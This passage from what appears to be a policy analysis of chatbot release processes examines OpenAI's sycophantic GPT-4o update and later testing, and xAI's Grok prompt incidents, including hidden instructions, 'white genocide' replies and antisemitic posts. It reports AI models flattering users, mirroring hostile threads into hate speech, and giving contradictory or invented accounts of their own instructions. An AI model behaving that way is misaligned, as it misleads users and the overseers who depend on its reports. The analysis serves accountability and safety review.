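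Three days later, in its May 2 post, OpenAI added that it had received a warning and launched the update anyway. Letting users choose among several personalities would help if the problem was one personality imposed on everyone, but it would not fix a release process in which good user ratings can outweigh an expert's objection. OpenAI therefore promised in the same post to change that process.

OpenAI's longer account still did not mention that the restored model was also too flattering, although Altman had said so on social media. OpenAI also did not say how much weight it had given to return visits. Outsiders learned about the choice between candidate versions and the importance of daily use only when the Times published its interviews in November.

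### What became of the promises

On May 2, OpenAI made four promises that outsiders can at least partly check. It said it would test for sycophancy before deployment, let behavior problems block a launch, add an opt-in "alpha" test for some updates, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

The sycophancy test appeared in August 2025 with GPT-5. For the GPT-5 system card, a public document on the model's safety testing, OpenAI gave models conversations resembling real use and scored their replies for sycophancy, with lower scores being better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its slower reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests, the main GPT-5 model's replies were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

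OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal while training GPT-5. This is a sensible way to reduce sycophancy, but it makes the published score less useful as a check, because a model can learn to avoid the sycophancy the scorer detects while remaining sycophantic in other ways. The A/B results are somewhat reassuring because they came from live conversations rather than a fixed set, but OpenAI did not say whether it scored them differently.

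OpenAI then stopped publishing its sycophancy score, at least for its everyday models. It reported none in the GPT-5.1 addendum of November 2025 or among the safety results in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). OpenAI may well still run the test, but readers can't tell from these documents whether sycophancy has gone up or down since GPT-5.

OpenAI instead published tests for two related problems, unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot and conversations in which the user shows signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared the default model of August 15 with an update released on October 3. The share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies rose from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance and from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health. OpenAI had built the tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model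 was likely to score low, and the numbers don't show how often it failed in ordinary use. But these tests did not exist when the August model launched, more than three months after OpenAI promised to treat behavior as a possible reason to block a release.

By November, the new tests were part of the safety review before each release. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on both tests than the October model, but better than the August one. OpenAI published both comparisons, much as the FDA asks device makers to compare each version with its predecessor and the original. OpenAI launched the model and said it would keep investigating. It had not published how large a decline would stop a launch, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.1 met a preset limit or whether someone judged the results acceptable after seeing them.

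OpenAI was still under the commercial pressure it had faced in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Turley declared a "Code Orange" because the safer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI described as more conversational, came out on November 12. The Times report does not show that the goal caused the small decline in the test scores, but the goal would have given OpenAI a reason to tolerate one.

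OpenAI's testing improved. For GPT-5.5 Instant, in May 2026, it used simulated users whose messages changed in response to the model, and it graded every reply in these long conversations. The model's score for emotional reliance showed no statistically significant decline. Its scores on two other safety tests fell significantly from its predecessor's, from 0.867 to 0.703 for gore and from 0.857 to 0.806 for sexual content. OpenAI released it with an extra safeguard against graphic erotic content and further protections for users it believed were under 18. It may be reasonable to compensate for a weaker model with safeguards elsewhere in the product, but the release shows that a significantly worse score on a safety test does not by itself stop a launch.

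These tests also don't cover the April problem. The blogger thezvi objected in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's mental health and emotional reliance measures for a related model checked only whether it had violated policy. A chatbot can call a bad business plan brilliant without violating any policy on psychosis or emotional dependence. OpenAI's release notes up to August 2026 list no launch withheld over personality, although companies seldom announce products they decide not to release.

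There is even less evidence about the alpha phase, which OpenAI had promised only "in some cases". OpenAI mentions no opt-in test of a personality update in those release notes. It did develop another way to test a model on realistic conversations without exposing users to it. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took real conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the final reply in each, and automatically labeled the results. It repeated the check for GPT-5.5 to estimate rates of disallowed content. If OpenAI also labeled those replies for sycophancy, it could compare the new model with the old one on the same messages before release. The check would still miss flattery that builds up over a long conversation, because the new model rewrites only the last reply.

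OpenAI has mostly kept its promise to announce changes. In May 2025 it published a note about an edit to GPT-4o's system instructions that affected only image generation, and in January 2026 it announced a system-prompt change to GPT-5.2 Instant's personality. According to a 2026 report by 9to5Mac, it also announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol tuned for everyday conversation and described the changes in style. One exception is a change to GPT-5 that does not appear in OpenAI's model release notes. After users complained in August 2025 that the model felt "colder", Altman told reporters that the company had updated its tone to make it "warmer", according to Asianet Newsable. OpenAI has disclosed known limitations less often. It listed some for a voice update in June 2025, including odd changes in pitch and sounds resembling advertisements, but most of its later notes on tone describe only improvements.

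The same notes list several later mistakes. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in replies flagged for their content. In March 2026, it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI didn't explain what had caused the habit, but a model could learn to use phrases that tempt the user to send another message if its developer rewarded engagement.

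On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at the Standard and Light settings because users preferred faster answers. It accidentally shortened the time at the Extended setting too, and restored it on February 4. The mistake didn't involve personality, but it was a simple case of leakage, in which a change meant for two settings altered a third. A check that the Extended setting still behaved as before could have caught it.

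Meanwhile, OpenAI has developed its most formal controls for more extreme dangers. The governance framework it published in May 2026 covers cyberattacks, weapons capable of mass casualties, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two months later, sets out controls for research, internal use and public release, with an emphasis on containing models and preventing misuse and misalignment. None of its headings concerns a chatbot's everyday personality. A new reward signal in a routine update could make hundreds of millions of conversations worse without making the model any more capable of a cyberattack, so controls designed for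 frontier risks may not apply to such an update.

The most visible change was one OpenAI had promised in the earlier post. By late 2025, users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, with options such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

### Would more process have been worth it?

OpenAI's process arguably worked well enough. The company completed the rollout on a Friday, softened the behavior on Sunday night and had the old model back by Tuesday. OpenAI itself said that its evaluations won't catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot problems with changes in tone or style. The o4-mini rollback suggests that monitoring can sometimes find a fault within days of release. Longer reviews would also delay good updates. The October 2025 update made ChatGPT much better at responding to people in distress, and every extra week of review would have left those people with the worse model.

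This argument is strongest for faults that people notice quickly and that a rollback fully repairs. People noticed the April update because its flattery was absurd. OpenAI's quick rollback removed the worst of the flattery but restored the March version, which had a milder form of it. That version had been live for four weeks before the update, and it stayed in service for another 100 days after the rollback, until GPT-5 became the default on August 7.

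A rollback also doesn't help people who have already acted on the chatbot's advice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporters don't attribute these cases to the April version, and some of the conversations began before it, so the count doesn't measure the update's effect. They also learned that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. It was relying on users to complain, which people have no reason to do when the chatbot has convinced them that they have made a grand discovery.

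Some additional checks would burden OpenAI more than others. An automated sycophancy test takes little effort to run on each candidate once someone has built it, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Listening to the Model Behavior team might have delayed the April update, including its improvements in science and mathematics, by days or weeks. Both burdens are modest for a product so widely used. Requiring an outside body to approve every update would be a far greater burden, and this case makes it harder to justify because OpenAI's own testers had already noticed that something was wrong.

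## Grok, February and May 2025: prompt edits made without review

Two edits to Grok's system prompt changed its behavior in February and May 2025. xAI has not described any test of either edit, whereas OpenAI put its April update through several rounds of testing and still released it. Both times, the first public reports came from people using X, the social network where Grok answers questions.

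### February: an instruction to ignore sources

xAI introduced its Grok 3 model on Monday, February 17, and Musk described it as "maximally truth-seeking". Within days, users were sharing screenshots in which it named Musk and President Donald Trump as major spreaders of misinformation, and others in which it said they deserved the death penalty. xAI dealt with the death-penalty answers by adding a line to the system prompt. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), this was a stopgap until the company found the cause. So xAI was already using the prompt to suppress embarrassing answers in the week of the launch.

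That weekend, an X user asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and print all the instructions it was following. eWeek reports that the list included "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." VentureBeat describes screenshots from a user called Wyatt Walls that show the same wording. The instruction also appeared in Grok's "Think" setting, which displays the model's reasoning before its answer. The reasoning included a reference to explicit instructions not to mention Trump or Musk. TechCrunch reports in *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025) that it reproduced this once.

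Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder who led its engineering, confirmed that the instruction was real. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him as saying that an employee pushed the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin said the employee was responding to the negative posts on X, had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He also said Musk was not involved.

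But according to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change. The Decoder reports that this happened before a larger update went live. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the employee asked nobody. Perhaps the employee included the line in a batch of edits that a colleague approved without reading closely. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked on X whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review. Either way, no technical barrier stopped a single employee's wording from reaching the live prompt.

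xAI removed the line soon after users pointed it out. TechCrunch found Grok naming Trump again by Sunday morning, February 23. Al-Sibai, in *Elon Musk’s Grok 3 Was Told to Ignore Sources*, describes a separate check in which Grok displayed its instructions without the line and said that people frequently identified Musk as a significant spreader of disinformation. xAI did not say when the employee had made the edit, so we don't know how long it was live.

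Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should", because xAI let users inspect its prompts. He had a point, since users found the instruction, and xAI admitted to it and removed it quickly. But users found it because they were already asking Grok about Musk for amusement. If the employee had told Grok to ignore criticism of a little-known company, probably nobody would have asked. The prompts also weren't entirely open, as The Decoder noted that the same prompt told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin said this was to keep the text from appearing in ordinary replies by accident.

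### May 14: "white genocide" under unrelated posts

At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt for the @grok account, which replies publicly when tagged in a post on X. The bot then began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white farmers there are victims of a racial extermination campaign. Journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed this claim.

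Many of the questions had nothing to do with South Africa, or with politics at all:

- Someone asked how many times the streaming service HBO had changed its name. Grok gave the right number, then started a new paragraph about white genocide, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- A baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how Grok supplied them and then turned to attacks on white farmers.
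- A user who posted a picture of a dog got a long reply about the killing of white farmers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).
- In another reply that Fortune reproduced, Grok went from advice on surviving a video game to the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer".

When users complained that an answer was off topic, Grok would apologize and then often bring up South Africa again.

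The replies did not always endorse the claim. Some called it debated, and some mentioned that courts had rejected it. But they still raised a conspiracy theory with people who had asked about baseball, and presented it as an open question.

xAI gave the time when the edit began but not when it ended. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behavior lasted several hours and that someone then deleted many of the replies. The Daily Beast found most of them gone by Wednesday afternoon. Together these reports suggest that the edit was live for about half a day or less.

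### What xAI said and what it left out

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and then posted a statement late on Thursday, May 15. VentureBeat printed it in full. xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its policies and values. It went on, "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident."

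The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to let the public comment on every change. It also promised checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. It said it was setting up a 24-hour monitoring team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

xAI did not disclose who made the edit, what the new text was, or how that person got around the review. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* noted that the company also didn't explain why the change had at first gone unnoticed. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* added that it said nothing about what had happened to the staff involved. In February, Babuschkin had at least given the wording, a motive and a rough description of the person.

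We can't be certain from xAI's statement that an employee made the edit. An Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2025) attributes it to one, and xAI's promise to restrict employees also suggests this. But Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide* notes that xAI never directly said so, and raises the suspicion that Musk made the edit himself.

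Gizmodo suspected Musk's involvement because of the timing. The day before the edit, Musk had shared a video of white crosses along a South African road, in a post claiming that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok whether this was true, its answer was that the crosses commemorated murdered farmers of any race. Musk had often promoted the idea that white South Africans face racial violence, so he had a reason to dislike that answer. Gizmodo acknowledged that it had no proof he was involved, and that xAI workers might have seen Grok's answers contradicting Musk and tried to make them more favorable to him. This second possibility resembles Babuschkin's account of the February edit, in which an employee saw posts that reflected badly on Musk and tried to help.

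### Grok's explanations of itself

Grok offered many details that xAI withheld. Defector (2025) quotes what Grok called the "verbatim instruction" behind the May replies. By Grok's account, the prompt told it to accept white genocide as real, to reflect that view "even if the query is unrelated", and to remain skeptical of "mainstream narratives" that dismissed the claim.

This text would explain the behavior, but that is weak evidence that it is genuine. A language model asked for its instructions may copy them from its prompt or make up something plausible, and the two can look identical. After xAI restored the old prompt, Grok could no longer read the edited one, because a model keeps no memory of earlier prompts. But it could draw on posts on X, where people were already guessing at the cause.

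Grok also gave contradictory explanations. Some users got the reply that its creators at xAI had instructed it to discuss white genocide, while CNBC got the reply that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea. After xAI published its statement, Grok's replies attributed the incident to a "rogue employee", which may have only restated the company's account in more colorful terms. When a journalist asked whether the employee was Musk, Grok replied that the boss wouldn't need to sneak around, but it had no way to determine who was responsible.

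The February instruction also came to light because users asked Grok for it. In that case we can believe the wording, because Babuschkin confirmed it and later checks found the line gone. For May, xAI confirmed only that an edit to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Outsiders had already suspected the prompt. Platformer cites two computer scientists who told 404 Media that someone would edit the prompt to change a chatbot very quickly, with no regard for the effect on everything else.

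### The Holocaust replies

On Thursday, May 15, a user asked Grok how many Jews had been killed in the Holocaust. Grok gave the established figure of about six million, but wrote that it was skeptical of this figure "without primary evidence" because numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". It also called the scale of the tragedy undeniable and condemned the genocide. The Independent (2025) noted that the US State Department's definition of Holocaust denial includes grossly minimizing the number of victims. Grok cast doubt on a figure that Nazi records and survivors' testimony support, though it did not propose a lower one.

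The next day, Grok attributed this answer to the unauthorized change of May 14 and said the problem had been corrected by May 15, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025). The Decoder wrote on May 19 that xAI itself had not clarified whether the edit was responsible. Grok's explanation also varied between replies. Futurism (2025) quotes one that attributed the answer to a programming error and another that described it as "nuanced, not skeptical".

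The edit may still have been the cause. If the recited text is accurate, an instruction to distrust mainstream narratives about South Africa could easily have affected answers about other history. That would be another case of leakage, in a subject where even a reader who knew about the South Africa line might not have looked for it. But the white genocide replies had stopped on Wednesday and the Holocaust answer came on Thursday, so either xAI had not fully removed the edit by then or something else produced the answer.

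One possible explanation is the ordinary prompt. The prompts xAI published after the incident included an instruction to be "extremely skeptical", as The Verge reported in *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. A general instruction like that could lead a model to doubt a well-established death toll. It probably wouldn't do so every time, since The Decoder found on May 21 that Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources.

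xAI could have settled this cheaply by putting the Holocaust question to Grok several hundred times with the ordinary prompt and several hundred times with the edited one, then comparing how often it expressed doubt. It has published no such test. The result would matter, because if the ordinary prompt was to blame, the fault lay in wording that xAI had approved, and stricter control over who may edit the prompt would not have removed it.

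### Unreviewed and unauthorized changes

A change is unreviewed if nobody except its author examined it before release. It is unauthorized if its author had no permission to make it. Changes are often both, but not always. A company might let a night-shift engineer edit the prompt in an emergency and have colleagues check it in the morning. That edit is authorized but unreviewed when it goes out. A careless reviewer might also approve an edit that company policy forbids, which would make it reviewed but unauthorized.

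Babuschkin called the February instruction "obviously not in line with our values" but cited no rule that the employee had broken by pushing it alone. He wrote that he wished the employee had talked to him or asked for confirmation, which suggests poor judgment more than a breach of access rules. The employee seems to have been allowed to change the prompt, and either nobody reviewed the edit or someone reviewed it badly. By xAI's account, the May edit was unauthorized and unreviewed.

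xAI's description of the edit as unauthorized is fair if an employee acted alone. But if someone senior ordered the edit or signaled that it would be welcome, the person who made it had permission in practice, even though the edit skipped review. xAI withheld the person's name, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was a security problem or a management problem.

A company can largely prevent unreviewed changes by having its software reject any edit that a second person has not approved. To prevent unauthorized changes, it also needs to restrict who can access the live system and log what they do there. These measures help little if the reviewer shares the author's motive. In February, an employee thought that shielding Musk would help the company, and a colleague who agreed could have approved the edit in good faith.

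### Had February already shown the need for mandatory review?

Of the three measures xAI promised in May, only the checks on employees' edits would act as a launch gate. De Kraker's question had pointed to the need for them in February, about eleven weeks before the May edit. Software teams routinely block code until a second person approves it, and the same rule would not have slowed xAI's emergency repairs much if a colleague had always been on call.

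In xAI's defense, the two lapses may have been different in kind. The February employee was apparently careless, while the word "circumvented" suggests that someone in May deliberately avoided an existing process. xAI may even have introduced or tightened that process because of the February incident. A rule that prevents careless edits won't necessarily stop a determined employee who can edit the live system directly.

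Still, February had shown that one person could change Grok's public prompt without anyone else reviewing the wording, and the obvious response was to prevent that. Babuschkin instead said publicly that the system was working. If xAI did add a review step afterward, employees could still bypass it, because in May the company again promised to ensure that they couldn't change the prompt without review.

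Mandatory review would also have been less certain to catch the February edit than the May one. If reviewers did see the February line and missed the problem, requiring review would not have helped unless they also knew what to look for. A simple automated test would have exposed the May fault without anyone having to judge the wording. Suppose, for illustration, that the May edit made Grok mention South Africa in one of every ten replies to unrelated questions. The chance that a test with 50 such questions would miss the problem is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The February edit would have passed the same test because it affected only answers about misinformation. Catching it would have required asking about Musk or Trump and comparing the answer with the one Grok gave before the edit.

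A round-the-clock monitoring team would also have been much less useful in February than on May 14, when the edit went live in the middle of the night in California and the bad replies were public and absurd. The February answers left out some sources, and an answer like that looks normal to anyone who doesn't know what is missing.

xAI kept its promise to publish the prompts quickly. xAI's GitHub page lists a public collection that covers both the Grok assistant and the @grok bot. Users no longer have to coax the text out of the chatbot and wonder whether it is real, and they can compare one version with the next. But people generally read a published prompt after it has gone live, so publication helps them find a bad edit and does not stop one. They also have to trust that the published text is the one in use. Someone who bypasses review to change the live prompt is unlikely to update the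 public copy, and by July xAI was still updating it by hand and it was incomplete, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out.

Publishing prompts also does not disclose changes made through other update channels. In April 2025, The Decoder found that Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, even when a reporter rephrased the question. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI had altered the model or adjusted its output some other way, but could not show which. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for transparency about those methods too.

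## Grok, July 2025: old instructions switched back on

In July 2025, two changes to Grok's instructions overlapped. xAI made the first on purpose and published it. The company said the second happened by accident when a code update switched on a block of retired instructions. With both in place, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" before xAI took it offline.

### The deliberate change

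Musk had been unhappy with Grok's politics for weeks. In June, a user complained that Grok had said violence from right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused the bot of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). He also asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the replies included claims that exposure to secondhand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of deaths.

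On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Around July 6, the company added two instructions to Grok's system prompt: to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were well substantiated. The exact date is uncertain. Czopek places the edit over the holiday weekend, while Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI-education nonprofit CivAI, dated it to Monday, July 7, in an interview for *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

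The words "well substantiated" made the second instruction look safer than it was. Grok itself had to judge whether a claim met that condition, and xAI had just told it to distrust many of the sources it needed to do so.

Users soon complained that Grok had moved to the right. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a reply that called electing more Democrats "detrimental", cited the conservative Heritage Foundation and recommended "needed reforms like Project 2025". This was a strong political slant for a bot that Musk had advertised as truth-seeking, but Grok's posts on July 8 were far more extreme.

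### The accidental change

The main source for the second change is xAI's *Update on where has @grok been & what happened on July 8th*, which the company posted from the bot's account late on Friday, July 11. At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code upstream of the @grok bot. The update unexpectedly appended a set of old instructions to the ones Grok was already receiving. xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 PM the next day, a little over 16 hours later.

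The block contained eleven instructions. Several covered routine matters, such as replying in the language of the post, including no links, and never promising to take an action. Others required Grok to be "maximally based" (internet slang for stating one's views without apology) and "extremely skeptical" of mainstream authority and media.

xAI then ran ablations to find out which instructions had done the damage. In a prompt ablation, a developer typically removes one instruction, sends the model the same posts again and checks whether the bad replies stop. This is much cheaper than the ablation OpenAI would have needed for GPT-4o, because nobody has to retrain a model. xAI blamed three instructions, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also reproduces:

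- Grok should speak bluntly and not worry about offending the politically correct.
- It should work out a post's tone, context and language, and mirror them in its reply.
- It should answer as a person would and be engaging, without repeating information already in the post.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its "core values" to be engaging. They also led it to reinforce any leanings users had already shown, including hate speech in the same thread, instead of answering responsibly or refusing.

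xAI published the whole block, whereas it had withheld the wording of the May edit. It did not publish the test posts, the number of runs or how often the bad replies appeared with and without each line. We therefore know which instructions xAI blamed, but not how strong its evidence was.

### How a hostile thread could steer the replies

None of the three instructions mentions Jews or Hitler, but they could still lead the model to produce such replies. When someone tags @grok, the software sends the model the developer's instructions along with the post and its thread. Ordinarily the model only has to answer the thread, but when xAI's instructions tell it to reflect the tone and context of a post, it also takes its style from the thread. If people there are sneering at Jewish surnames, a sneering reply would comply with the instructions.

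The instruction to be engaging without repeating anything makes this worse. Grok has to add something to what people have already said, and in a hateful conversation the easiest addition is a more hateful remark. The line about not being afraid to offend weakens the usual reason for not making one.

Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread it reads next time. Suppose, for illustration, that each of its replies is 20% harsher than the post it answers and that users match its tone. After five replies, the conversation is about two and a half times as harsh as at the start. If each reply were 20% milder instead, the conversation would be about a third as harsh. A small change in how Grok responds to tone can determine whether a thread calms down or escalates.

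Some of the July 8 exchanges fit this pattern. Czopek quotes a user who assumed there was a problem and asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem". Grok named Hitler. When a user asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok described rounding people up, stripping their rights and using camps.

ChatGPT's prompt before the April repair contained a similar instruction to match the user's tone, if the extract Goldman reported is genuine. Such an instruction mostly risks flattering the user in a private conversation, but on X anyone could post something vile, tag Grok and get a public reply in the same tone.

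### What the official account leaves open

On July 9, before xAI had published its explanation, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". This is compatible with the ablation results, since an instruction to mirror people's posts makes a bot easier to manipulate. But it makes users sound mainly responsible for the episode. xAI's later account put more of the responsibility on the company, because xAI had instructed Grok to mirror people.

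Neither explanation fits every reply. Samaa TV's *xAI issues apology for horrific behaviour by Grok AI chatbot* quotes the historian Angus Johnston, who rejected xAI's account because Grok had started one of the most widely shared antisemitic exchanges with no earlier bigotry in the thread. Engadget also reported that Grok sometimes brought up the Nazis unprompted. A rule about matching the tone of a thread can't explain replies like these.

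The replies about Jewish surnames may be an intermediate case. Czopek writes that they followed a post in which a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg called children who had died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok may have been matching the post's cruelty, but Grok added the antisemitism in the reply that Czopek quotes.

xAI also left the deliberate edit out of its statement. Yet the company had removed the "politically incorrect" line from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). It may have done so as a precaution while it looked for the cause, or because staff thought the line had contributed. There are four possible combinations of the two changes:

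| | Without the deliberate edit | With the deliberate edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the retired block** | Grok before about July 6 | Grok until 11 PM on July 7: complaints of a rightward tilt |
| **With the retired block** | No published result | Grok on the night of July 7 and on July 8: praise for Hitler |

The missing result matters most because it would show whether the retired block alone makes Grok praise Hitler. If it does, the deliberate edit was an earlier, separate political controversy. If Grok praises Hitler only when the retired block and the deliberate edit are both present, xAI's explanation left out half of the cause. xAI could have filled in the table with the same posts it used for its ablations.

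xAI's own records might also help. "Deprecated" instructions are normally ones a company once used, but xAI did not say when it had used these or what happened when it did. If Grok ran on them for weeks without praising Hitler, something else must have changed since then, and the deliberate edit would be an obvious possible cause. However, xAI later restored similar wording, apparently without setting off another outbreak on the same scale, which is some evidence against that explanation.

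The other possible cause is the model itself. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the posts had probably come from a "soft launch" of Grok 4, which xAI was about to release, and that a real fix would probably require retraining. Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* quotes Ringer describing output filters and prompt changes as "Band-Aids". xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying model and that no other service using a Grok model had been affected. Outsiders can't check these claims, but if they are true, they are strong evidence against a faulty new model, which should have misbehaved in other services too.

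Willison quotes a narrower and stronger objection from the software developer Ian Bicking, who thought it "very credulous" to blame the system prompt, because a prompt tweak can't push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. Bicking argued that even if the prompt did unlock the behavior, the fact that it could do so this easily suggested a looser approach to safety. Since xAI published all eleven instructions, an outsider could test this by giving them to several companies' models along with the same hostile threads. If only Grok praised Hitler, restoring a safe prompt would leave the underlying weakness in place, and another bad prompt could expose it again.

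### Did a code change trigger any testing?

xAI wrote that it follows standard procedures to test performance and behavior before releasing changes to @grok. It then described those procedures, but only for a new model. First it tests the model alone for intelligence and "general hygiene". Then it connects the model to the bot's software and tests the two together, including the system prompt and tools, against the range of personas found on X. Red-teaming forms part of this second stage.

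Those end-to-end tests are the right kind for this fault because they test the instructions and the model together. But xAI never said that it ran them on the July 7 update. Most likely, xAI ran the full set of tests for new models but not for ordinary code changes. A programmer who didn't intend to change what Grok said would have had no obvious reason to request a personality test.

Alternatively, xAI may have tested the update and missed the problem. A test that imitates the usual mix of conversations on X will contain few like the ones that went wrong. If one thread in a hundred is openly hateful, a random sample of 300 includes about three, and Grok could get an excellent average score by answering the other 297 acceptably. After the incident, xAI simulated the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies, which is a much better test for this fault. It also added "pre-release processes",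 which it did not specify.

A simpler release check could have worked without running the model. Before releasing any code that handles prompts, xAI could have assembled Grok's complete instructions for a few sample posts, using both the old code and the new, and compared the two texts. For an update that wasn't meant to change the instructions, the texts should have been identical apart from details such as the date. The eleven extra lines would have made the update fail this check within seconds, without anyone having to predict their effect. Ordinary code review is less reliable here because the reviewer sees the change to the code but may never see the prompt it produces.

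Monitoring after release was also slow, even though xAI had promised a round-the-clock team in May. The company released this update late at night and wrote that it observed the bad responses "on the morning of July 8". Even if staff noticed them only just before noon, Grok kept posting for another three hours.

xAI could have stopped the damage without finding the guilty lines, by restoring the code from before 11 PM and running the ablations afterward. It did not say whether it considered this. Perhaps nobody connected the posts with an update that wasn't supposed to affect Grok's wording, especially when the company had a more obvious suspect in the prompt it had just edited.

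Czopek reports that at about 7 PM Eastern time on July 8, the Grok account announced that xAI had taken action to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Such a filter would help whether the fault lay in the model, the prompt or the code, because it examines the finished reply. xAI did not list it among the fixes it published three days later.

### The public prompts pointed to the wrong lines

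xAI's public collection of prompts worked reasonably well for the deliberate edit. Journalists and programmers found the new wording within a day or so and quoted it accurately. For the accidental change, the collection misled them. On July 10, Willison guessed that the two lines added that weekend were the root of the problem, and Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek much the same: turn up the dial for political incorrectness and "you're going to get a flood" of it.

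The next day xAI blamed different lines. Willison found that the line about offending the politically correct wasn't in the history of the published prompts. At least part of Grok's prompt on July 8 had therefore never been public, even though xAI had presented the published prompts as a safeguard after the May incident.

Willison thought xAI should make the collection update automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. This would publish edits that someone might otherwise forget to publish, but it might not have exposed the July block. If the system published the prompt file before other code added eleven lines to it, the public copy would be current but incomplete. To reveal such additions, xAI would have to publish the full instructions as sent to the model, with users' private information removed.

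In its statement, xAI promised to publish the bot's new system prompt. The Decoder, in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, found that the revised instructions still encouraged politically incorrect claims, but now only if Grok had "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". They also directed Grok to treat viewpoints from both X users and the media as biased. That was a sensible precaution because Grok had just been echoing X users, though it still had to decide which evidence was good enough.

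xAI then seems to have updated the collection irregularly. In late October 2025, its GitHub page showed that the prompts were last updated on September 2, although the company had updated one of its programming tools that same week. xAI may not have changed the prompts in those weeks, but readers couldn't tell whether it had made changes without publishing them.

### The New York Times replay test

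The published prompts let The New York Times recreate older versions of Grok and compare their answers. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago, under system prompts that xAI had used at different times.

| Version | What xAI had changed | What the Times found |
|---|---|---|
| May 16 | Starting point for the comparison | Grok wouldn't say whether the left or right had been more violent since 2016 "without neutral statistics" |
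| July 6 | Allowed "politically incorrect" claims | Grok associated the left with more violent incidents |
| July 8 | Withdrew that permission after the Hitler posts | Answers moved sharply left; Grok described the number of genders as "potentially infinite" |
| July 11 | Directed Grok to be more independent and not to trust the media blindly | More than half of the answers were further right; Grok recognized only two genders |
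| No system prompt | Product sold to businesses | Answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini |

The examples and the comparison with the version without a system prompt come from The Decoder. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* describes the leftward swing after the July 8 posts and its reversal a few days later. On July 15, xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

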